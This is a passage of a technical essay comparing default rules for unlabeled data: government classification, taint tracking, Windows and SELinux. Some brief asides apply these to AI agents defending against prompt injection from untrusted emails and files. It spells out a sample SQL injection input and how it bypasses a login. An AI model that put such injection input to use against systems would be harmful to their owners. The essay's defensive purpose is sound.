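Appeals produce much more dramatic numbers. In its first months, in 1996, an interagency panel considered 32 documents that agencies had refused to declassify in full. It released 26 in full and significant parts of another five, and fully upheld the agency on only one. But these were old documents, on subjects such as the Berlin crisis, and someone had cared enough about each to appeal. The panel's decisions are good evidence that agencies keep secrets for too long, but little evidence that the original labels were wrong when officials applied them.

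Cost figures have a similar weakness. The oversight office estimated that in 1996 protecting classified information cost the government $2.6 billion, excluding the CIA, which classified its own estimate, and cost contractors another $2.6 billion. Those sums cover guards, background checks and training for all classified information, whether or not it deserved protection. The office also found it almost impossible to separate the cost of protecting classified data on computers from the cost of protecting other sensitive data, since each machine was secured for the most sensitive data on it.

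More recent figures are no more reliable. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, roughly $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, and the Information Security Oversight Office could not tell whether spending had changed or only the accounting. The greatest harm from excess secrecy may not appear in any of these budgets. Members of the declassification board argued at a public event in November 2025 that it slows the sharing of intelligence that allies and agencies need.

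### Why officials lean toward secrecy

An official who releases something harmful can lose a clearance or a job or, in serious cases, go to prison, but will probably never hear about having classified something harmless. Bush's order required original classifiers' training to cover the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for failing to protect secrets.

The earlier calculation for a single item, which gave a threshold of about 0.5%, can be adapted to show how strong this pressure can be. Suppose a leak still does 1,000 units of harm and a needless restriction 5, but the official bears only a hundredth of the harm from a needless restriction, because other people do the waiting. The official's own threshold is then 0.05/1,000.05, or about 0.005%. On those figures, the official would classify an item with a 1-in-10,000 chance of being sensitive, and a sentence about significant doubt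 in an executive order is unlikely to change that.

Presidents have tried to discourage overclassification. Bush's order encouraged people with authorized access to challenge classifications they considered wrong and protected them against retribution. Obama's allows penalties for improper classification as well as for leaks, though agencies seldom impose them. A challenge still takes time and mostly benefits people other than the challenger. Harper therefore proposes paying employees whose challenges succeed and fining the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify. Neither idea has had a government-wide trial.

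Whoever chooses an agent's default may face the same lopsided incentives. A security team will have to explain a leak to the board, while users are the ones who get weaker answers if the default is too strict. A company that wants a sensible default would have to measure both leaks and weaker answers, and hold the same people responsible for both.

### Protected without a marking

Agencies can't post tax records, contract bids or police files online, even when they are unclassified and contain no national secrets. US agencies long protected such material with their own markings. In 2010 the White House replaced these with a single program, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), through Executive Order 13556. The order describes the old arrangements as an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" that had led to inconsistent marking and safeguarding.

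Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy already requires agencies to protect. Under the program's 2016 regulation, the duty to protect it depends on its content, even if the marking is missing. An employee who finds an unmarked file of medical records must handle it as CUI, while an unmarked cafeteria menu needs no protection. Under the 2010 executive order, officials must not designate information as CUI when there is significant doubt about whether it qualifies.

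Agencies are supposed to review their older documents and mark any that qualify. They may waive this requirement where it would be too burdensome, as it often is with a warehouse of paper. The waiver ends when someone reuses the information, since a new document containing it needs a proper marking. Agencies with a waiver can therefore put off labeling older information until someone uses it.

This rule is careful and demanding because it replaces the default with a judgment about content, and the reader has to know which laws apply. Agencies were supposed to take the basic step of issuing their own CUI policies by the end of 2020, but only half had finished by late 2024, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. The pandemic caused some of the delay, as did a White House review that led agencies to wait for new rules. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expected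 to finish at the end of 2029, so an agent that waited for complete labels would probably wait for years.

The British government has used a simpler system since April 2014, with three levels (OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET) and no "unclassified" level beneath them. Nearly all routine government work counts as OFFICIAL, and staff don't have to mark it. They mark only more sensitive material, using either a higher level or the handling instruction OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE.

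An unmarked British document therefore has a known status. Staff protect it with ordinary precautions, share it with people who need it for their work, and publish it only after someone decides to. Suppose an agent in a British ministry reads ten unmarked documents and drafts a briefing. If the default were public, the agent could send the draft to a journalist. If the default were "this user only", it couldn't send the draft even to a colleague. If it treats the documents as OFFICIAL, it can share the draft with the colleague but needs an official's approval before sending it to the journalist.

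This kind of baseline also avoids most label creep. The join of any number of OFFICIAL documents is still OFFICIAL, so reading more unmarked material never restricts the agent further.

The baseline has two weaknesses. It depends on authors marking whatever needs more protection, so a SECRET report that has lost its marking gets only routine care. It is also less useful for work with people outside the organization. British officials write to outsiders every day and judge what each letter may contain, whereas an agent with a fixed "inside only" rule would have to stop at every letter.

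## Taint tracking in programs: marking the bad or marking the good

The rules for classified documents deal only with secrecy. Taint tracking provides better evidence about trust. It is a simple form of information-flow control that follows a single mark, usually meaning "came from outside", through a program, and programmers use it to keep hostile input away from dangerous operations. Some systems treat unmarked data as safe by default, while others treat it as suspect.

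Halfond, Orso and Manolios (2006), in *Using Positive Tainting and Syntax-Aware Evaluation to Counter SQL Injection Attacks*, explain the danger with a website's login form. A visitor types a name and a PIN, and the site's program pastes both into a request to its database, written in the query language SQL:

`SELECT acct FROM users WHERE login='doe' AND pin=123`

If the visitor types `admin' --` as the name and 0 as the PIN, the program builds this instead:

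`SELECT acct FROM users WHERE login='admin' --' AND pin=0`

The extra quotation mark ends the name early, and the two dashes turn the rest of the line into a comment, which the database ignores. The database therefore returns the administrator's account without checking the PIN. This attack is called SQL injection. Like prompt injection, it makes text supplied as data act as a command.

A taint tracker marks the name as soon as it arrives from the form, which is the source. When the program joins the name to the rest of the query, the mark carries over to the result, a step called propagation. The database call is the sink, where the tracker checks for the mark before the query runs. Before that, the program may pass the name through a sanitizer, a function that makes input harmless (for example, by rejecting quotation marks) and then clears the mark. Clearing the mark is a form of endorsement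 that is only as reliable as the sanitizer.

### The forgotten source

Traditional trackers mark data from known untrusted sources and treat everything else as trusted, which Halfond and colleagues call negative tainting. Positive tainting marks data from known trusted sources and treats everything else as untrusted. The two designs classify data the same way if the list of sources is complete, but differ if somebody forgets a source.

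According to Halfond and colleagues, developers first assumed that only direct user input needed a mark, but attackers then used browser cookies and uploaded files, and later server variables and the database itself. Under negative tainting, each overlooked source left a vulnerability, which can be hard to detect even after an attack. Overlooking a trusted source under positive tainting instead causes a false alarm, which a tester can see and correct. The paper presents positive tainting as an application of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

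The number of sources developers have to list also matters. Suppose an application has twelve untrusted sources and three trusted ones, and its developers have a 5% chance of overlooking any given source. Under negative tainting, the chance of at least one security hole is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Under positive tainting, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%. An agent's sources are even more unbalanced, because almost all of them other than the user and the developer are untrusted.

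### Positive tainting in practice

Halfond and colleagues built positive tainting into WASP, a tool for Java web applications. It is unrelated to the AI-agent benchmark of the same name. WASP automatically modifies an application so that each character of text can carry its own trust mark. Text the developers wrote into the code, such as `SELECT acct FROM users WHERE login='`, is trusted. Anything that arrives while the application is running is untrusted unless the developers listed its source in a configuration file.

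Just before a query runs, WASP splits it into its grammatical parts and requires every keyword and operator to consist entirely of trusted characters. Names and numbers can come from anywhere, because banning all untrusted text would block every login. "doe" and "123" pass because they appear only where values belong. In the attack, the extra quotation mark and the two dashes come from the visitor and act as operators, so WASP blocks the query.

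The researchers tested WASP on seven applications, five commercial and two written by students. A master's student who had experience with security-testing tools but didn't know the technique prepared 41,449 attacks from 30 basic attack strings. Of these attacks, 12,616 succeeded without WASP and none succeeded with it. WASP also allowed all 5,602 legitimate requests, although the student had deliberately filled them with SQL keywords, quotation marks and comment symbols. It added an average of 5 milliseconds, or 6%, to each request, and 19% in the application it slowed most.

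This is a very good result for a strict default, but the conditions were favorable. All seven applications built their queries from text in the code plus values from users, so the list of trusted sources was complete from the start. The tests therefore couldn't measure how many false alarms developers would get if they forgot a source. Halfond and colleagues expected most such alarms to appear before release, and gave WASP a "learning mode" that reports where in the code the offending text came from. The tests also left out attacks that need several steps, such as storing a malicious string in the database for a later query to pick up.

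Some applications keep parts of their commands outside the code. Bugzilla, a web-based bug tracker, stores pieces of queries in its database. Trusting the whole database would let attackers plant commands there, while distrusting it would break legitimate searches. Halfond and colleagues suggest marking this text separately and allowing it only to form search conditions on two named fields. An agent could treat a shared to-do list similarly, letting its entries trigger calendar reminders but not payments.

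WASP's narrow check is harder to apply to agents. SQL has a fixed grammar that separates commands from values, whereas "please forward this to Marco" may be an order or a sentence in an email that the user wants summarized. Tool calls have more structure than prose, so a system could accept any text in the message body but require the choice of tool and recipient to come from trusted content. Enforcing that rule would mean tracing those choices through a language model, which is much harder than tracing characters through a Java program.

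### Perl's taint mode

Perl, a programming language widely used for early websites, has taint tracking built in. According to the Linux Documentation Project, its taint mode starts automatically when a program runs with different privileges from the person who started it. Programmers can also turn it on themselves, and the project recommends it for most Perl programs that need to be secure.

In taint mode, Perl marks all input from outside the program as tainted, including command-line arguments, environment variables and file contents, but leaves text in the program's own code unmarked. This is negative tainting, since the mark means "untrusted", but it covers nearly every way that data can enter. Programmers therefore have few sources to remember to mark themselves, as long as Perl itself reads the data.

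Perl then blocks tainted data from operations that could do damage outside the program, such as running a shell command, writing to a file or deleting one. According to the secure-coding guide from SEI, a software research institute, a program that passes tainted text to `system()`, which runs other programs, stops with a fatal error. Perl does let programs read a file whose name is tainted and print tainted text. Allowing printing makes taint mode less of a nuisance, but it also lets a website send one visitor's malicious script to another visitor's browser without any error.

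Perl's security manual explains that one tainted value taints the whole expression, because checking every operation separately would be inefficient. In one of its examples, the expression `($arg, 23)` discards the outside argument and yields the number 23, which is still tainted. As an exception, if a program uses a tainted value to pick one of two fixed phrases, the chosen phrase is untainted, even though an outsider determined the choice.

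A programmer clears the mark by matching the data against a pattern and capturing some or all of it. For a filename from a web form, the pattern `^([\w.-]+)$` accepts only letters, digits, underscores, dots and hyphens, so it rejects a name containing a semicolon, which could add a second shell command. The pattern `^(.*)$` accepts any line of text and captures it unchanged, but this also clears the mark. Perl doesn't check how strict the pattern is and treats any capture as a deliberate decision to clear the mark.

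The mark can also disappear by accident. Values lose it when a program uses them as keys in a hash, Perl's standard lookup table, so a program that counts visitors by name ends up with unmarked copies of unchecked names. Capturing text with a pattern match also clears the mark, even when the programmer only wants to extract the year from a date. Modern Perl Books' *The Hasty Generalization of Language Features* (2012) uses taint mode as an example of how people draw the wrong general lesson from a language feature. A safer design would clear the mark only through a command with no other purpose, so that a reviewer could find every place where someone decided to trust outside data.

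Even with these gaps, taint mode found real problems. When Bugzilla's developers discussed turning it off in 2015, one of them recalled that introducing it had exposed a "huge number" of security issues, even though the team had already audited the code for known types of problem (Baetz, 2015, *Taint mode*). This is one developer's recollection, long after the events and without a count, but a broad default should bring this kind of benefit because auditors find only what they think to look for.

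Those who wanted to turn taint mode off argued that it slowed Bugzilla down and broke other people's code. Markham (2015), in *Taint mode*, pointed to a time-zone module that had broken at least once because its developers didn't test with taint mode on. Another developer thought a 10% slowdown was acceptable for security, but Markham considered 10% a lot for anything. Nobody in the exchange had measured the slowdown. Schwigon (2021), in *Benchmarking Perl*, later found that Perl built without taint support ran real-world code about 1% to 5% faster on average.

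Around that time, Perl's maintainers were considering making the feature optional, as *Making Taint support optional in Perl* (2021) explains. They were looking for features to tidy away that few people used or that had turned out to be a bad idea. Perl's *Configure option for not including taint support* adds that programmers now have many other security concerns, that taint mode "isn't widely used", and that supporting it slows down every program, even those that never turn it on. The proposal kept taint support as the default when building Perl.

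### Ruby removes its taint mechanism

The programming language Ruby borrowed taint checking from Perl. Ruby marked input as tainted, and programmers called the `untaint` method on input they had checked. A numbered safety level determined which operations rejected tainted data.

Ruby's maintainers removed the mechanism in stages. In 2013 Yukihiro Matsumoto, Ruby's creator, agreed to drop safety level 4, the strictest. Maeda reported in *Remove $SAFE* that only one application used that level, a diary program called tDiary, and that one of its developers had also agreed to drop it. JRuby, another implementation of Ruby, had long gone without safety levels.

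*Remove $SAFE, taint and trust* (Naruse, 2019) proposed removing the rest of the mechanism. People had used taint checking in the early days of web programming but no longer did, and the libraries that handled input usually didn't support it. Naruse wrote a small web program using Rack, a library that passes web requests to Ruby programs, and found that the text after the question mark in a web address was not marked as tainted, although any visitor can type anything there. The mechanism had also caused several security vulnerabilities, and Naruse considered it too much work to maintain for what it offered.

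Other maintainers also complained. One often saw tests fail because of the safety levels, and another pointed out that every time a program joined two strings, Ruby had to check both for the mark. Endoh (2019) reported in October that everyone at a developers' meeting had agreed to the removal, and version 2.7 dropped the tracking. The related methods stayed for a while because many libraries still called them, but they did nothing. Even so, Jeremy Evans, who did most of the work, had to arrange changes in about 25 code repositories.

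Rack, a widely used Ruby library, shows how negative tainting can fail without anyone noticing. Ruby treated unmarked text as safe, so when Rack stopped marking text as untrusted, programs kept working but lost the protection. Positive tainting would have treated the same text as untrusted without any help from Rack. It would not have solved Ruby's other problem, which was that hardly anyone turned the checks on. It might have made that problem worse, because more errors would have given people more reason to leave the checks off.

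### Too much taint and too little

WASP, Perl and Ruby mark pieces of text in a high-level language. Other trackers monitor the machine instructions of compiled programs, where it is harder to say what counts as "derived from" outside data. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) describes two kinds of error. Overtainting marks a value that does not derive from a tainted source, which typically causes a false alarm. Undertainting misses a flow from a source to a sink, so a real attack goes undetected.

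Reducing missed attacks can increase false alarms. Suppose a program uses a number from the network to look up an entry in a table, then jumps to the address it finds there. If the tracker checks only whether the entry itself is tainted, an attacker can choose a number that leads to any untainted address in memory. The tracker can catch this attack by also tainting any entry looked up with a tainted number. But tcpdump, a standard tool for inspecting network traffic, legitimately uses the first byte of each packet to select the function that prints that type of packet, so the stricter rule would raise an alarm on practically every run.

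Information can also flow without being copied. Suppose a program reads a number *x* from a user and contains the line "if *x* = 1, set *y* to 1". The user now influences *y*, though no part of *x* was copied into it. Researchers call this an implicit flow, and Perl's exception for fixed phrases ignores one. A tracker that observes only a single run cannot detect such flows accurately, because it doesn't know what the program would have done with a different input. Schwartz and colleagues suggest also analyzing the program's code, or choosing which error to risk for each application. Clause, Li and Orso found in *Dytan* that most existing tools followed only copied data, and they built a general framework that could track both kinds of flow.

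Basic taint tracking never removes a mark, which leads to label creep, or what Schwartz and colleagues call taint spread. Some marks are plainly unnecessary. For example, programs for ordinary PC processors often set a value to zero by combining it with itself using the XOR operation. The result is zero whatever the input was, but a simple tracker marks it anyway. Some tools detect this particular case.

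Other cases need judgment. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a short scrambled code. An outsider can influence the code but cannot practically choose it, so for some purposes a tracker can treat it as clean. In *Static Analysis part 5*, the security researcher Flake (2009) asked whether the length of a tainted string is itself tainted, whether checking the string's limits makes it clean, and what happens if those limits are wrong. He called the subject a "can of worms". Agents raise similar questions. If an agent reads an untrusted email and reports only that it has 212 words, the number can hardly contain an instruction, but a rule that always joins labels would still mark it as untrusted.

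### Critics and replies

One form of pointer tainting marks a value as tainted if a tainted number was used to look it up. A pointer is a value that gives a location in memory. Researchers disagreed about the technique, and in 2009 Asia Slowinska and Herbert Bos argued that it had serious built-in problems with both false alarms and missed attacks. One of its uses was catching keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types. A computer looks up each keystroke in a table to find the matching character, so a tracker that ignores lookups soon loses track of the typed text. A tracker that follows them can spread the mark to data unrelated to typing and flag innocent programs as keyloggers. Slowinska and Bos concluded that pointer tainting was unsuitable for detecting keyloggers automatically, and at best of some value against attacks that corrupt a program's memory.

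*Tainting is not pointless* (2010) replied that the critics had conflated two uses. It argued that many of their objections applied to analyzing malware but not to protecting a program's memory, for which the technique remained promising. In *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless*, Slowinska and Bos (2010) maintained their objection to pointer tainting but conceded the value of tainting in their subtitle, "But We All See the Point of Tainting". The dispute was about how far the mark should spread, and the answer depended on the use. Protecting memory requires noticing when outside data reaches a few sensitive places, while catching a keylogger requires following private text through an entire computer, where the mark has many more chances to reach something harmless.

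Another common complaint was that taint tracking was slow, and the same critics helped make it faster. Bosman, Slowinska and Bos (2011), in *Minemu*, wrote that existing trackers typically made programs about ten times slower, which ruled out most everyday use. They designed a new tracker from scratch and reduced the slowdown to between 1.5 and 3 times for real applications. *podft* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2023) still describes slowdowns of more than tenfold on large programs. Agents can largely avoid this slowdown, because a system that labels whole messages has only a few labels to combine before each tool call, which takes far less computing than running the language model.

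Precision has been harder to improve. Yan and Yin surveyed existing trackers and found that every one either missed flows or marked too much, and that many were quite imprecise. The developers had written their spreading rules by hand without proving them correct, so Yan and Yin proposed using formal methods. These can show whether a rule for adding two numbers is correct, but not whether an organization should trust a particular source.

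TaintDroid, a tracker that researchers built for Android phones in 2010, is an example of a usable compromise. It followed private data, such as the phone's location and the user's contacts, to see whether apps sent them over the internet. To keep phones responsive, it used a single mark for a whole array of values or a whole message between apps, so one private item could taint everything stored or sent with it. Ignoring implicit flows prevented much further spread, but it meant that an app could evade the tracker by using "if" statements to rebuild private data piece by piece. TaintDroid was therefore better at exposing careless apps than apps designed to hide what they were doing.

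TaintDroid's default for secrecy was permissive: it treated unmarked data as free to leave the phone. This worked because the phone's own software supplied location and contacts, and could mark them reliably as they came in. A positive version, which treated all data as private unless someone had marked it harmless, would probably have flagged nearly every message an app sent.

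## Windows and Linux: four rules for files and packets without a label

A taint tracker follows data through one program while it runs. An operating system also has to label files that outlast the program that made them and network packets from computers it doesn't control. Because Windows and Linux run on so many ordinary machines, their developers could not choose a default that stopped everyday work. Between them, the two systems have four different rules for unlabeled files and packets.

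| Item without a label | How the system treats it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Windows file with no Mark of the Web | As a local file | Office does not apply its block on macros from the internet |
| Windows file with no integrity level | As medium integrity | Ordinary programs can change it, but a program running at low integrity cannot |
| Linux file with no SELinux label | As a special "unlabeled" type | Confined programs can hardly use it |
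| Network packet with no SELinux label | As a special "unlabeled" type | Programs can usually send and receive it |

### The Mark of the Web

When someone downloads a file or saves an email attachment, Windows attaches a record called the Mark of the Web, which contains a zone number showing where the file came from. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* lists five zones: 0 for the computer itself, 1 for the local intranet, 2 for trusted sites, 3 for the internet and 4 for restricted sites. By default, only files from zones 3 and 4 get the mark. This is negative tainting, because Windows marks suspect files and treats the rest as local.

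Office uses the mark to decide how to handle macros, which are small programs inside documents. Attackers often send malicious macros in attachments. Office used to disable the macros in a marked document but show a button that enabled them with one click. In 2022 Microsoft replaced the button with a link to more information. A user who still wants the macros now has to open the file's properties and select "Unblock", which deletes the mark.

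The change reached preview users on April 12, 2022. Microsoft then paused the rollout and resumed it on July 27, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* reported. Businesses on the slowest update schedule got the change in January 2023, and the planning program Project didn't get it until August 2024.

Office still runs macros in a marked file if the file is in a trusted folder, a trusted publisher has signed the macros, the organization's policy allows them, or the user enabled that document's macros before the change. These are all forms of endorsement, and some are very broad. Microsoft warns that trusting a publisher means running every macro validly signed with the same certificate, and that adding a website to the trusted sites also gives the site extra permissions unrelated to Office.

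Treating unmarked files as local is probably the only rule that would have worked. When an accountant builds a spreadsheet with macros, the file never passes through a browser, so no program has a reason to mark it. If Office blocked every unmarked file, it would block the accountant's own spreadsheet and every document that predates the mark. Downloads mostly arrive through a few browsers and email programs, which can mark them.

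When a program fails to add the mark, nothing visibly breaks, which is the same weakness that Rack exposed in Ruby. Microsoft documents several ordinary ways a file can arrive unmarked. A disk formatted with the older FAT32 file system, as many USB sticks are, cannot store the mark. Files that the OneDrive sync program downloads don't get one, and neither do files that a user opens from a SharePoint site with the "Open in Desktop App" command.

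Suppose an outside contractor uploads a spreadsheet to a company's SharePoint site. One employee downloads it with a browser that treats the site as part of the internet, so the file gets the mark and Office blocks its macros. A colleague's sync program fetches the same spreadsheet without a mark, and the block doesn't apply. The block therefore depends on how each person got the file. Microsoft suggests "Open in Desktop App" as a way for a finance department to keep using its macros, but cautions that anyone who can add files to SharePoint could add malicious ones.

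The opposite mistake also happens. An employee who opens an in-house file by typing the server's numeric IP address may find its macros blocked because Windows doesn't recognize the address as part of the company's network. This error is at least visible, and an administrator can fix it by adding the server to the right zone.

An agent that relied on this mark would have the colleague's problem whenever it read a synced folder. It could not tell a file that someone in the company wrote from one that an outsider uploaded, because neither has the mark. A missing mark therefore gives an agent weak evidence that a file is trustworthy.

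### Windows integrity levels

Windows Vista introduced a separate set of labels that, according to Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?*, restrict less trustworthy programs running under the same user's account. Before Vista, Windows mostly decided what a program could do based on who was running it, so a hijacked web browser could change any file its user could.

Each running program has an integrity level. The main levels are low, medium, high and system. Most programs run at medium, programs with administrator rights at high, and the operating system's own services at system. Internet Explorer at the time ran at low in its "Protected Mode", because Microsoft assumed that everything the browser received from the internet was untrustworthy. Files and other objects also have levels, and by default a program cannot modify an object at a higher level.

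Windows treats an object without a label as having medium integrity, according to Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design*. Files normally have no label, because Windows does not automatically label files or registry keys (entries in its database of settings) when an ordinary program creates them. Files on a computer upgraded from an earlier version of Windows also had no labels, so the default initially applied to practically all of the user's files.

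According to Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control*, treating unlabeled objects as medium integrity protects them from low-integrity code. If the default had been low, the browser could have modified any unlabeled file that its user had permission to change, which the labels were supposed to prevent.

A default of high would have stopped people from saving changes to their own documents, because ordinary programs such as word processors run at medium. Microsoft describes a related problem with giving each file the level of the program that created it. User Account Control, a Windows feature, makes administrators work at medium until they approve a task that needs more rights. With the feature turned off, everything an administrator runs is at high, so every document they created would get a high label. If someone later turned the feature on, the administrator's programs would run at medium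 and get an "Access Denied" error when opening those documents.

Medium works because most programs already run at that level, so the default changes nothing for them. The few programs that run at low can no longer modify the user's files. The default fitted Microsoft's design goals, which included little disruption to existing software and no configuration by users or administrators.

The default is right for most files, so Windows adds labels only to the relatively few that need a different level. When a low-integrity program creates a file, Windows labels it low so that the program can reopen its own temporary files and add to them. The LocalLow folder passes its low label to anything created inside it, even by a program running at medium. Files placed directly in the top folder of the system disk, usually C:\, inherit a high label so that ordinary programs cannot tamper with installers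 an administrator has copied there.

The same default applies to files created by high-integrity programs. Windows protects these with its older file permissions, which usually works, but Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* describes a gap. Each user's personal section of the registry has no explicit label and therefore counts as medium. Programs with administrator rights commonly read their settings from it, although any medium-integrity program run by the same user can change those settings. Microsoft kept this arrangement for compatibility and advised developers to store sensitive settings elsewhere and to check whatever their programs read.

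### Why Windows could ignore label creep

Windows avoids label creep because its integrity levels restrict writing but generally not reading. A program that opens a low-integrity file keeps its own level. Older designs were stricter. The Biba model, an early set of rules for protecting integrity, forbids a program from reading anything less trustworthy than itself. A variant called the low-water mark allows the program to read such data but then lowers its level, much as an agent's context label becomes untrusted when the agent reads an outside email.

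Microsoft rejected the low-water mark because a program may already have many high-integrity files open by the time it reads a low-integrity one. Closing them all would disrupt the program, but leaving them open would be dangerous because other low-integrity programs could now interfere with a program that still had access to those files. An agent mostly avoids this problem if the system checks labels before every tool call, since permission for one call doesn't carry over to the next. The problem returns when a tool keeps something open between calls, such as a browser session logged in to a bank.

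Because Windows leaves reading unrestricted, a malicious document can exploit a flaw in the medium-integrity program that opens it and then run code at medium integrity. Microsoft acknowledges that there are many attacks of this kind. It designed the system on the assumption that programs handling untrusted data either run at a lower level or check the data first, but Windows does not enforce this. The levels also do not keep files secret. The low-integrity browser could read the user's documents and make network connections, because blocking this would have broken everyday tasks such as uploading a photo.

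Medium is therefore a poor model for an agent's default, even though it suited Windows well. It protects files from untrustworthy programs, but the files themselves may be what threatens an agent. A system that gave an unlabeled email a middle level of trust and let the agent act on it as usual would repeat the part of the Windows design that Microsoft knew was open to attack.

### SELinux locks up unlabeled files

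Security-Enhanced Linux, or SELinux, is a set of additional access controls built into Linux. It gives every running program and every file a label called a context, whose most important part is a type. A web server might run with the type `httpd_t` and be allowed to read files of the type `httpd_sys_content_t`. A set of rules, called the policy, lists what each type of program may do, and SELinux denies everything else. In the common "targeted" policy, the tightest rules apply to selected programs, called confined programs, such as network services.

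A file with no label gets a special type, `file_t` or `unlabeled_t` depending on the version. Fedora Project's *Decision tree for diagnosing AVC Message signatures*, a troubleshooting guide for one of the main Linux distributions, explains that confined programs ordinarily cannot access such files. A web server cannot serve an unlabeled page, even one meant for the public.

Supporters can defend this strict default because unlabeled files should rarely exist. A Fedora Project help message states that no file on an SELinux system should ever have the type `unlabeled_t`, and that finding one is a sign of a serious labeling problem. This usually happens because someone ran the computer with SELinux turned off or added a disk from a machine that didn't use it.

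A label can also stop being valid. According to *objects.md* (Grift, 2020), a proposed addition to the SELinux handbook, SELinux treats a program or file as unlabeled once administrators load a policy that no longer recognizes its label. SELinux also gives some objects the unlabeled type temporarily, until it can read or work out their real labels. The type therefore covers three situations that an agent's designer might want to distinguish: content that never had a label, content whose label is no longer valid, and content whose label the system has not yet determined.

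### Relabeling and its traps

Repairs are usually simple because the policy lists which label belongs at each location. For a newly added disk, the administrator runs the `restorecon` command, which gives each file the label listed for its location. After SELinux has been off, it is safer to relabel the whole system during a restart.

The strict default can prevent a computer from labeling its unlabeled files. Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes*, the current guide for a widely used commercial version of Linux, warns that a computer with unlabeled files may fail to start. The startup manager, systemd, needs certain files before it can launch the relabeling service. If those files are unlabeled, SELinux may deny access to them, and the relabeling service then never runs.

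Red Hat's solution is to start the computer in "permissive" mode, in which SELinux records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. The administrator relabels the files, checks the record for remaining problems and then turns enforcement back on. A company that introduced a strict default for its agents would probably need something similar, because the tool that assigns labels has to read unlabeled content. A trial period in permissive mode would also show how many tasks the default would stop.

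Turning SELinux off makes the problem worse. Files created while it is off have no labels, so the longer it stays off, the more files the strict default will block when it is turned back on. Partly for this reason, Red Hat advises against disabling SELinux. It recommends permissive mode for troubleshooting because SELinux still labels files in that mode, though not always correctly.

Red Hat's *Relabeling a File System*, part of the older instructions for version 5 of its system, also warns that relabeling a running computer can make it unstable, and that nobody can reliably relabel `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. Relabeling `/tmp` is probably unreliable because a temporary file's location reveals little about it. The system can label a file in the web server's folder as a web page, but `/tmp` holds files from many different programs.

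On SELinux systems, people often didn't notice wrongful refusals as soon as Saltzer and Schroeder had argued they would, because the policy's "dontaudit" rules kept some denials out of the logs. Developers used these rules to hide harmless denials, but some also hid denials caused by missing labels. In *Reduce the amount of "dontaudit" rules pertaining to unlabeled_t*, Mojžíš and Malík (2024) proposed turning many of them off by default in Fedora 41. They pointed out that mislabeled disks often cause these denials and that an administrator who notices the problem can usually fix it easily. Their proposal would make existing refusals visible without blocking anything new, though it would also make the logs longer.

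For an agent, the equivalent would be to report which unlabeled source stopped a task, so that someone has a chance to label it.

### SELinux lets unlabeled packets through

SELinux can label network traffic too. One method, SECMARK, uses the computer's own firewall to label each packet by details such as its address. The labels stay on that computer. Another method labels traffic by who sent it, and the sending computer can include a label with the data. Both methods are optional. Miettinen (2020) notes in *Improve network_support.md*, a draft revision of the handbook, that SELinux's network controls are off until an administrator turns them on through the policy or loads SECMARK rules.

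Without such rules, packets have the type `unlabeled_t`, which is routine for packets but signals a serious fault on a file. CentOS, another Linux distribution, published policy source code that includes a standard permission to receive unlabeled traffic. According to a comment in the code, every program that uses the network needs this permission on machines without labeled networking. Linux sends and accepts unlabeled traffic by default, according to a configuration file from AlmaLinux, which includes a warning that a mistake in changing this could disable networking.

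SELinux therefore has opposite rules for unlabeled files and unlabeled packets. An administrator can label every file on a machine, and the labels stay in place. But nobody can make the rest of the internet send SELinux labels, so a strict rule for packets would cut the web server off from its visitors.

In the policy for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5, a comment beside the permissive rule called it a "temporary hack" until SELinux supported labels on packets. When an update removed the rule, SELinux blocked traffic for a user named Stefan, who had to add the rule back by hand and asked the developers to keep it until they had something better. Years later, *SECMARK unlabeled_t & application access* (Rijken, 2015) quoted a list of active rules, one of which let every type of program send and receive unlabeled packets.

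Not every version of Linux seems to have done this. Another message in *SECMARK unlabeled_t & application access* quotes Sven Vermeulen, who warned in 2015 that most programs were not allowed any access to unlabeled packets. He added that as soon as the firewall starts labeling, every packet without a specific label gets the unlabeled type. On a system like this, an administrator who labeled only the web server's packets could cut off most other programs from the network. A strict default is most disruptive just after labeling begins, when only a few items have labels.

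### When the labels disappear

*Using SELinux and iptables Together*, by a developer of Fedora's SELinux policy, describes a danger of the permissive rule. The developer wanted to keep services that start with the computer away from outside networks while letting programs started by the user, such as a browser, connect anywhere. That required the firewall to label packets as internal or external. But every program was allowed to use unlabeled packets, so if someone turned the firewall off, the packets would have lost their labels and the services could have reached outside networks too.

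To fix this, the author collected the permissions for unlabeled packets in a separate policy module, `unlabelednet`. Fedora behaved as before unless an administrator disabled the module, in which case confined programs could use only packets that had a label and a rule allowing them. An ordinary laptop could keep the permissive default, while an administrator who had labeled all the traffic could switch to the strict one.

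Deciding on the labels took longer. The author had given up on the idea several times because the number of packet types kept growing. One type per service would have been too many, and one for each combination of service and network would have been even worse. The author expected the policy to become impossible to write. The final version had just three types: internal packets, external DNS (address lookup) packets, and all other external packets. The last type was a catch-all, so every packet got a label.

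A catch-all like this is still a default, but it is more informative than "unlabeled", which means only that no rule matched. "External" is a guess about where a packet came from, and the policy can state which programs may use external packets. An agent's designer could likewise label anything from an unrecognized source "outside the company", provided the list of inside sources is complete enough.

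### Fallback labels for known computers

Administrators can also label traffic from computers that cannot label it themselves. According to the manual for NetLabel, the Linux component that handles such labels, an administrator can either block all unlabeled packets or assign them static "fallback" labels based on where they come from, such as a particular address. This resembles the single-level devices of military computers, where one decision covers everything that arrives on a channel.

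Suppose a hospital has a scanner that sends images to a server but does not support SELinux. The administrator assigns a label to the scanner's address and adds a rule that lets only the image archive program receive traffic with that label. If the administrator also turns off the setting that accepts unlabeled packets, the server refuses traffic from computers that have no assigned label. Paul Moore, one of the developers of these controls, added separate checks for labeled and unlabeled traffic to the kernel, the core of Linux, so that a policy can also restrict only some programs to labeled traffic.

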